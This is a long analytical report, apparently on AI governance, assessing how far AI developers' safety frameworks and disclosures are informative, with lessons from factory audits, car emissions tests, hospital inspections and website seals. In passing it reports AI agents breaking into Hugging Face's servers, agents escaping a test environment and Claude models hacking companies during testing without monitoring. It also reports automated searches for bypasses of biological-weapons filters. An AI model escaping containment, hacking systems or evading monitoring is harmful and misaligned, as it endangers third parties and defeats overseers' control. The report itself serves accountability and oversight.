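| Anthropic, dangerous models | Won't train or deploy them without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Has its own safety plans, but "cannot commit" to following its recommendations for the industry alone | Looser |
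| Anthropic, testing | Tests specified in advance | A strong argument that the risk is low, with no fixed list of tests | Vaguer |
| Anthropic, disclosure | Key information about tests and releases | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review required in some cases | Stricter |
| OpenAI, release | Nothing above "medium" risk | High-capability models allowed if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Vaguer |
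| OpenAI, rivals | No exception | May reduce safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Looser |
| OpenAI, persuasion | One of the tracked risks | Handled outside the framework | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, security against misuse | A lower standard | Adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups | Stricter |

The first row shows the most important change. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy so that this was no longer an unconditional promise. Anthropic says that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace,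 and the one that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hadn't happened yet.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, gives a personal account of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One of his original goals was to make developers work urgently on safeguards, since a company that had promised not to train a certain model without them would have to build them first. Anthropic now relies on its Frontier Safety Roadmap to create that urgency. The roadmap is a list of public goals that Anthropic says "are not hard commitments". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters, and compared the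 system's performance with that of the people who look for such flaws in its bug bounty programme. This is some evidence that public goals can still lead to safety work, though Anthropic set the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than leaving promises in place that the company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem right. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, outsiders who trusted the old promise were mistaken, and the new text gives them a better idea of what to expect. But they can't find out whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise, because the company withdrew it before having to act on it.

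OpenAI gave different reasons for its revision. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for safeguards. The framework explains that persuasion didn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The row on release also needs a qualification. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but that rule applied to the risk left after safeguards, so a very capable model could still have qualified for release. OpenAI replaced the rating with a judgment about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and outsiders can't easily tell which is more demanding.

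Google DeepMind's changes to its framework look more like ordinary tightening. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described version 3 as covering more kinds of risk and assessing them more carefully. Version 3.1 raised the security standard.

### What happens if a rival is less careful

OpenAI may lower its safety requirements if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. This exception is narrower than some reports suggested. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions would prevent OpenAI from lowering its requirements secretly, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

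Anthropic's version instead lists when the company will hold back. If a model crosses its threshold for automated research and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay the model until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. In the more likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are less careful, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

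A clause like this makes a framework less informative about what a company would do alone. But it could make the promise more believable, because outsiders know that commercial pressure gives a company a reason to break an unconditional promise.

### Revisions close to the threshold

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of stronger protections for more dangerous models, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company applied the standard for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that the relevant dangers came mainly from many users getting past its safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. That may be correct, but the company reached this view just before the stricter version would have applied.

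On 8 July 2026, Anthropic similarly specified that it wouldn't count its automated research threshold as met if progress was constant or slowing, even if AI had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. It said that the threshold was meant to capture the start of AI rapidly improving itself, and had "proven difficult to operationalize". Its August Risk Report assessed the company's models as of 15 July, one week later.

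METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that those models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from the private version of the report that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. In the earlier example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a year's progress equivalent to about 76 times as much computing power, compared with 81 at the threshold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate those two numbers. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed, so the judgement was close and the review does not show that Anthropic's claim was false.

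A company can learn from experience and improve a badly worded rule, and a threshold that nobody has approached before will probably need rewording. But if the company changes a rule shortly before it would apply, outsiders can't tell whether it is fixing a mistake or avoiding a constraint. The change log at least shows them the dates of the changes.

### What keeping the promises has cost

The clearest test came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*). Under its framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

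OpenAI slowed its model development in 2026 but didn't stop it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned run on hold. Astra training and testing could continue wherever it met new security requirements, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. New monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

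Whether this kept the promise depends on whether the new requirements count as the missing standard for Critical models. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether they do. It had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but in August 2026 it was still planning the update.

Two weeks of training and a fifth more computing power are a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. But they are weaker evidence that the framework binds OpenAI, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers only weeks before. The announcement gives both the break-in and the Critical finding as reasons, and a company with no framework might also have paused after such an embarrassment. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape by agents from a test environment in late September and paused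 training for the second time in three months. Both pauses followed incidents, so they are less convincing than a pause before anything had gone wrong would be.

Anthropic's use of ASL-3 in May 2025 comes closer to this. The company applied the stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. The required filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, but the precaution didn't stop the release.

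In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Outsiders would need dates and amounts to use this as evidence. Anthropic has also begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, which should be riskier for a company with more to hide.

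A bigger test began on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall pace.

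Under the 2025 policy's general promise, Anthropic might have been unable to continue after reaching a threshold like this without much stronger safeguards. Under the current policy, it plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and publish its progress for outside review. These plans will take money and staff, but none requires a pause. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

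Outsiders will also struggle to judge the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions.

### Alleged breaches

Anthropic was the first to report its own breaches. After one year under its policy, it listed four ways it had fallen short. For example, one round of tests was three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that none of this had made its models less safe. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

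*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a later and more serious lapse, in which the filters were missing from those chats for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Its current policy requires it to report such deviations, so the disclosure requirement worked even though the safeguard had failed. But readers of the February verdict had been relying on a protection that was partly switched off, and no outsider seems to have noticed.

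In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cybersecurity. The framework lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for using such models internally at large scale, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and said the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

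The framework's text supports both readings. The column on risks includes the condition of long-range autonomy, but the column on safeguards omits it. An outsider can't show that a company broke a rule this unclear, just as Claesen and colleagues couldn't count deviations from vague preregistrations.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outsiders, including the UK's AI institute, had tested the model. The dispute was mainly over what the pledge required rather than over the dates.

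Other failures fall outside what the frameworks clearly cover, because the clearest rules concern release and the worst incidents of 2026 happened before it. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that companies often run their models internally with key safeguards off, as Gioino reports. OpenAI had acknowledged that safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude models weren't under the monitoring it uses for public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Developers do have good reasons to test models without safeguards, since they need to know what the models can do.

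### Early and late publishers

Most companies published their first framework after a pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and others joined later. They promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

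METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published a frontier safety policy by 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023. Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul pledge, probably knowing it was coming. The other nine, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, published theirs afterwards. xAI released a draft in time for the Paris summit and planned to finish it within three months, but took about six.

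If companies that published safety frameworks late resemble the late joiners of Climate Challenge, they should be less careful than the early publishers. The Stanford index allows a rough comparison. Four companies in it published pre-release risk tests along with their models. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, were early publishers of frameworks, and the other two, AI21 Labs and IBM, aren't on METR's list. Google, the other early publisher, wasn't among the four, and neither were the late publishers Amazon, Meta and xAI. This fits the expected pattern, but a change at one or two companies would erase it.

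Companies that published early have also revised their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two to publish, made the most visible retreats. They may have become less careful, or they may have promised more to begin with. Counting retreats would favour the companies that committed to least, as it would with preregistrations.

### When publication becomes law

Legislators have started to turn these voluntary documents into legal duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The European Union's AI Act is mandatory, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI as one way to show that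 they comply with it.

| Law | What companies must disclose | Which false statements it punishes | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, unless reasonable and made in good faith | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework | Similar to California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
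| EU AI Act and code | The full framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and public summaries where needed to reduce risk | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an official request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states also require companies to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Besides requiring publication, California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A company that ignored its framework used to risk only its reputation, but now the state attorney general can take it to court.

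The company still writes the rules, however, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The California fine is also small. A company at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. If holding back a valuable model for a month would cost the company tens of millions, that fine alone won't make it wait. The EU's fines grow with the company and could outweigh the gain from releasing early.

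*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies know the most about the technology, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The report is largely a guide for officials and doesn't measure whether companies have become more careful since the law passed.

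Singer and colleagues consider several basic choices still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate companies' claims, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors now have jobs that give them an interest in the subject. One is at Anthropic, an adviser to the report is at OpenAI, and another contributor works at the California office that receives the incident reports. They did the work before taking those jobs, and the call for more checking wouldn't obviously suit the companies.

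### Boilerplate or a costly lie?

Once the state can fine a company for breaking its safety framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to make the framework vaguer. The company can satisfy a duty to publish by promising "appropriate" safeguards, a promise that is hard to break. Meyer and Rowan would expect the company to maintain the framework for the authorities and run its daily work by other rules.

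Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents to comply with the law. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Separate documents make sense if the law requires many details that have little to do with the largest risks. But they also let a company put its more ambitious promises in a document that a regulator will find harder to enforce.

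The separate document is partly substantive, though. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for the four risks in the EU code: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The year before, OpenAI had dropped persuasion, which overlaps heavily with harmful manipulation, from its voluntary framework. So it apparently addressed manipulation publicly because of the legal duty.

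The best evidence that legal liability makes companies more candid comes from securities law. A company selling shares to the public is liable for serious misstatements in its prospectus, and investors generally don't have to prove that it meant to mislead them. Anthropic's first filing, on 26 October 2026, warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it disclosed that it had met its threshold, and removed a sentence saying it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, so investors got the news in a document where omitting it could have been expensive.

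This example covers one company over two weeks, and Anthropic might have published the same facts anyway, since it had promised to say more soon about its acceleration. A prospectus is a special case because investors who lose money have a strong reason to sue. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can bring a case, and would have to discover that a statement was false. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which could help uncover false statements.

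A legal duty therefore probably makes companies more careful about factual claims, such as whether they ran a test or switched on a filter, but it does much less to make them promise anything difficult. How much outsiders gain will depend on how detailed a framework has to be, which is one of the choices Singer and colleagues leave to California. If officials accept a promise to take "appropriate measures", the wording is so vague that a company can hardly make a false statement about having kept it.

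## Which designs have kept certificates informative in other industries?

Laws like California's can punish a false statement about safety, but only after someone discovers it is false. In most of the schemes above, the producer controls much of the checking. It may choose and pay the auditor, practise the test, know when the auditor is coming, or decide whether to apply for a certificate at all. Research on factories, cars, hospitals and websites helps show how each kind of control affects how informative a certificate is. Only the factory study is a randomised experiment, so the others are weaker evidence about causes.

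### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its air and water pollution and reports to the state's pollution board. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

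Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Of the 473 factories in two regions that appeared to need an audit from a private firm, they randomly moved about half to a new system for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so that the least accurate auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

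Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at factories under the old system, where auditors didn't expect it. This let the team compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. The table shows how many readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Independent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old: factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
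| New: random assignment, central pay, repeat checks | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, while independent readings showed that 59% did. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest firms.

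About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the board's focus on punishing the worst polluters. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

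These effects are causal because Gujarat's factories had no say in which system they got, whereas researchers choose whether to submit a Registered Report. The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty because it depends partly on a few factories in the comparison group with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall in pollution to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping the readings because those factories had a record of violations.

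The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment or central pay would achieve alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat checks would be weaker if the factory could still hire the most lenient auditor.

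Two years is also a short time for auditors to find ways around a new system, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the system costs $1,300 per factory and that the benefit from lower pollution is $7,300.

### Whether the test resembles real use

Even an honest auditor will report a misleading number if producers have learned to do well on the test. The longest record of this comes from European cars.

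Before a new car goes on sale in the European Union, a laboratory test determines its official carbon dioxide emissions. Because a litre of petrol always releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide, buyers can also use this figure to work out how much fuel the car should use. Many governments base car taxes and subsidies on it, and EU standards adopted in 2009 require carmakers to meet targets for the average across their new cars.

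*From Laboratory to Road* (2019), a report by the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compares official figures with actual fuel use for about 1.3 million vehicles in eight countries. Cars from 2001 emitted about 8% more on the road than in the test, and cars from 2017 emitted 39% more. In a 2016 fact sheet, ICCT calculated that less than half of the improvement in official figures since 2001 had happened on the road.

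Some gap is expected. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review of the causes, confirms that driving style, traffic and a car's equipment all have a large influence. But these factors explain why a gap exists better than why it grew almost fivefold. For driving style alone to explain the growth, Europeans would have had to become much more wasteful drivers every few years.

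Carmakers' behaviour is a more likely explanation for the growing gap between official and on-road fuel consumption. Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee, in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), attribute much of the growth to gaming. The old test allowed carmakers to start with a fully charged battery, for example, and leave out the weight of optional equipment. The timing fits too, since the gap more than doubled between 2009 and 2015, just after the EU adopted its standards. But some of the growth may have been less deliberate. An engine that switches off when the car stops saves more fuel in a test with long stops than on a motorway, so a carmaker that adopted this technology simply to save fuel would still have improved its official figures more than its cars' fuel economy on the road.

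Reynaert and Sallee also argue that car buyers could gain on balance from gaming, even if it fooled them, because it cost carmakers less than real fuel savings and carmakers passed some of the difference on as lower prices. That is a fair point about buyers, but lower prices don't help anyone who relies on the official figure to find out how much a car pollutes.

### What a new test and on-board meters changed

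Regulators replaced the test with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is closer to real driving. The WLTP applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. Regulators could instead have given the official figure less weight, as Frankel and Kartik recommend for measures that are easy to manipulate.

The gap immediately shrank to about 8% for cars registered in 2018 and tested under the new procedure (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*). The new test caused most of this drop, because it raised the official figures while people went on driving as before. For a car that emitted 139 grams on the road, an 8% gap would mean an official figure of about 129 grams, up from 100 under the old test.

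It is less clear whether carmakers have since started to learn the new test. ICCT (2024) found that the gap among German drivers had grown to 14% for cars from 2022. But the Dutch research institute TNO (2025) found that the gap in the Netherlands fell between 2018 and 2022 and rose only after that.

Better data now come from the cars themselves. According to the European Environment Agency, new cars since 2021 have had to carry meters that record how much fuel or electricity they use and how far they travel. A carmaker can prepare a car for a day of laboratory testing, but to get an equally low figure from a meter, it would have to reduce the car's consumption over years of ordinary driving. Díaz and colleagues used meter data from nearly 8 million cars. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

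| Cars and test | Source of road data | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 15 sources in eight countries | 8% (2001) | 39% (2017) |
| New test, without plug-in hybrids | German drivers' reports | 8% (2018) | 14% (2022) |
| New test, without plug-in hybrids | On-board meters | 18% (2021) | 19% (2023) |
| New test, plug-in hybrids | On-board meters | 265% (2021) | 401% (2023) |

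The rows aren't directly comparable. For cars from 2021 to 2023, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of only 11% to 12% in German drivers' reports, which include few company cars, and 18% to 19% in the meter data. The small rise in the meter data is uncertain because the data covered only 13% of the relevant cars from 2023. Without an adjustment for which cars were in the sample, the 2023 gap is about 23%. For ordinary cars, the new test has remained much more accurate than the old one, and any new learning by carmakers has been slow so far.

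Plug-in hybrids, which run partly on a battery that the owner can charge, are different. Their official emissions depend heavily on an assumption about how often they run on electricity. Díaz and colleagues blame the gap mainly on this assumption, because owners drive on electricity much less than it implies. A carmaker can lower a plug-in hybrid's official emissions by giving it a longer electric range, even if its owners rarely plug it in.

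The latest official data, which the European Environment Agency (2026) published in September, cover cars registered in 2024. The campaign group Transport & Environment analysed them in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* and found that plug-in hybrids emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in the official test. In one year, their official emissions had fallen by 15% while their real emissions had risen by 5%.

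This makes the official figures very misleading for someone choosing between types of car. T&E estimates that conventional cars from 2024 emitted 169 grams on the road, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less. If the gap for conventional cars was still about 19%, their official figure would have been about 142 grams, which would have made plug-in hybrids appear to emit 83% less. Buyers could still have ranked cars correctly by their official figures if every car had the same percentage gap.

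The error also affects how the EU judges its progress. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding cars with no tailpipe emissions, such as electric cars, they estimate that official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%.

The meters have exposed these errors, but good outside data doesn't automatically correct a certificate, and the correction can take years. The EU had planned to reduce the share of electric driving assumed in the official figures in late November 2026. The day before the change was due, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Potter in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. After that, the Commission wants to update the assumption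 regularly from real driving data. The proposal still needs formal adoption. T&E says the car industry's trade group had lobbied to cancel the change.

### Whether the producer knows the checker is coming

An on-board meter records ordinary operation, while an inspector usually sees only a few days of it. In Gujarat, auditors under both systems booked their visits in advance, so a factory could have run its filters properly only on the day of the audit. The colleges' repeat visits were unannounced for this reason.

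American hospitals offer evidence on how much people change their behaviour when an inspector is present. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, inspects them without announcing the date. In a 2017 study, Michael Barnett and colleagues compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. They used records of about 1.7 million admissions at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, all under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

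Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues estimated a reduction of 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions. Major teaching hospitals had a larger drop, from 6.41% to 5.93%. Death rates returned to their usual level after the inspectors left.

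Barnett and colleagues' study was close to a randomized experiment. Patients can't time a heart attack to avoid an inspection, and those admitted in inspection weeks had similar characteristics and reasons for admission to those admitted in other weeks. It is therefore reasonable to think the inspections caused the fall in deaths. As a check, the team shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real fall was larger than 99.5% of the changes this produced.

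The effect is small, however, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction, 0.01 to 0.22 points, only just excludes zero. The team also found no significant change in one common hospital infection or in several other measures of safety. Nobody knows what the staff did differently. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, one of the researchers, Anupam Jena, suggests that staff may concentrate better under observation and that hospitals could try to reduce distractions all year. Healthcare Dive gives an estimate of 3,600 fewer deaths if large teaching hospitals stayed as vigilant throughout the year, but that assumes staff could keep it up.

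The finding is less reassuring for people who rely on accreditation certificates. A surprise visit keeps a hospital from spending weeks preparing, but staff can still be more careful once they see the inspectors. If their extra caution saves lives, inspectors are seeing better care than patients usually get. An announced inspection would probably be even more flattering, because the hospital could also prepare beforehand. But the study included no announced inspections, so it can't show how much more accurate surprise visits are. It also didn't compare accredited hospitals with others, so it can't show whether accreditation identifies the safer ones.

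Barnett and colleagues could detect the change only because hospitals record deaths every week, whether or not an inspector is there. Outsiders can learn more about normal conduct from routine records like these, or from the readings of a car's meter, than from a visit, provided the producer can't easily falsify the data.

### Who applies for the certificate

In a voluntary scheme, a certificate can mislead because of which producers apply for it, in addition to any errors the checker makes in measuring them.

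In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified how sites handled personal information. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with findings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so the many simple, low-risk sites in the uncertified group don't fully explain it.

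Most certified sites could still have been safe, even though they were more than twice as likely as other sites to be untrustworthy. If 2% of other sites were untrustworthy, for example, a little over 4% of certified sites would be. But visitors would have judged sites better by ignoring the seal than by taking it as reassurance.

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* calls this adverse selection, meaning that a scheme attracts the applicants it most needs to keep out. A famous shop has little need for a seal because customers already trust it. Edelman points out that a dubious site has much more to gain, especially if visitors have seen the same seal on dozens of honest sites. Spence's condition therefore fails in a new way, because dubious sites benefit more from the seal even if it costs both kinds of site the same.

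Strict entry rules could keep them out, but certifiers may have little reason to enforce such rules. A certifier paid only for the certificates it issues loses money by rejecting applicants. Auditors in Gujarat similarly had to please their customers.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants on average failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This doesn't settle the matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 websites are dubious, and that 20 of those and 190 of the 950 honest ones apply for a seal.

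| Group | Sites | Dubious sites | Share dubious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| Non-applicants | 790 | 30 | 3.8% |

A certifier that rejects 12% of applicants turns away about 25 sites. If it can recognise the 20 dubious ones, it can reject them all, and the seal becomes an excellent signal. If it rejects sites roughly at random, about 9.5% of the certified sites will still be dubious. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, so outsiders need to know which sites were rejected.

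TRUSTe's point about required changes is stronger, because it suggests that certification had a production effect. A site could have improved its privacy practices to get the seal and still been worse than the average site without one. The dispute is also partly about what the seal was meant to show. TRUSTe's standards were about informed choice over the use of personal information, so a site could meet them by disclosing what it did with people's data. Edelman looked instead at whether the site was safe to use. But many visitors probably thought a seal with "trust" in its name meant more than disclosure.

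The finding comes from a comparison, not an experiment, so it doesn't show that getting the seal made any site worse. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman's earlier version of the study, contrasts the seal with a competitor, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements and seemed to be a modestly good sign. This fits the argument that lax entry rules caused the problem, although two seals are too few to prove it.

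A compulsory scheme should avoid adverse selection because every producer must join, so the worst can't gain by being the keenest. But they may still stay out. Around three in ten of the Gujarat factories filed no audit in a given year, under either system, although they legally risked closure. The pollution data suggest that the factories missing under the old system included some of the dirtiest.

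## How could AI safety disclosures be built to stay informative?

Developers currently take little risk when they exaggerate how safe their models are, because many claims in system cards are too vague to prove wrong and outsiders usually lack the access to check the rest. Researchers and legislators have proposed several remedies, most of which would make exaggerations easier to discover, either by making claims more precise or by letting outsiders check them.

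### When exaggerating pays

Suppose that a developer gains an amount G by overclaiming, perhaps because it can release a model a few weeks earlier. Someone discovers this with probability q. The developer then forfeits the gain and loses a further amount F in fines, lawsuits or departing customers. Its average profit from overclaiming is

(1 − q)G − qF

so overclaiming pays unless q exceeds G/(G + F). The table assumes a gain of $10 million, which is purely illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured what an overstated safety claim is worth.

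| Further loss on discovery (F) | Overclaiming pays unless the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 91% |
| $3 million | 77% |
| $10 million | 50% |
| $90 million | 10% |

The top two rows show the highest fines for a first violation and a later one in Illinois, which are the same in New York. Those fines alone would deter only a developer that expected to be caught nearly every time. A shareholder lawsuit or the loss of a large customer might cost $90 million, in which case a chance of discovery just above one in ten would be enough to deter the developer.

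The formula also overstates how well the fines deter, because it assumes that the developer gives up everything it gained. If the developer kept the $10 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if discovery were certain.

### Rewriting a claim so that it can be wrong

A typical system card might contain the sentence "Our testing indicates that the model does not pose significant additional risk in biology." Nobody could show that this is false, because the developer hasn't defined "significant" or named a result that would have changed its conclusion. The table shows how the developer could make a checkable claim instead. All the figures are invented, but most of the entries follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

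| Part | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model is worse than a biology graduate at troubleshooting virology experiments. |
| Threshold | Before testing, we told the UK's AI Security Institute that we would drop this claim if the model scored 40% or more, the average for 30 biology graduates. |
| Test | An outside laboratory wrote 200 questions and has never shown them to us. |
| Access | The laboratory had the release version, with and without safeguards, for ten working days. |
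| Tester | We paid the laboratory (named here) a fixed fee. It may publish anything except hazardous details. |
| Result | Without safeguards, the model answered 57 of 190 questions correctly (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 37%). We submitted no other version. |
| Deviations | The laboratory dropped 10 questions because its experts disagreed about the answers. |

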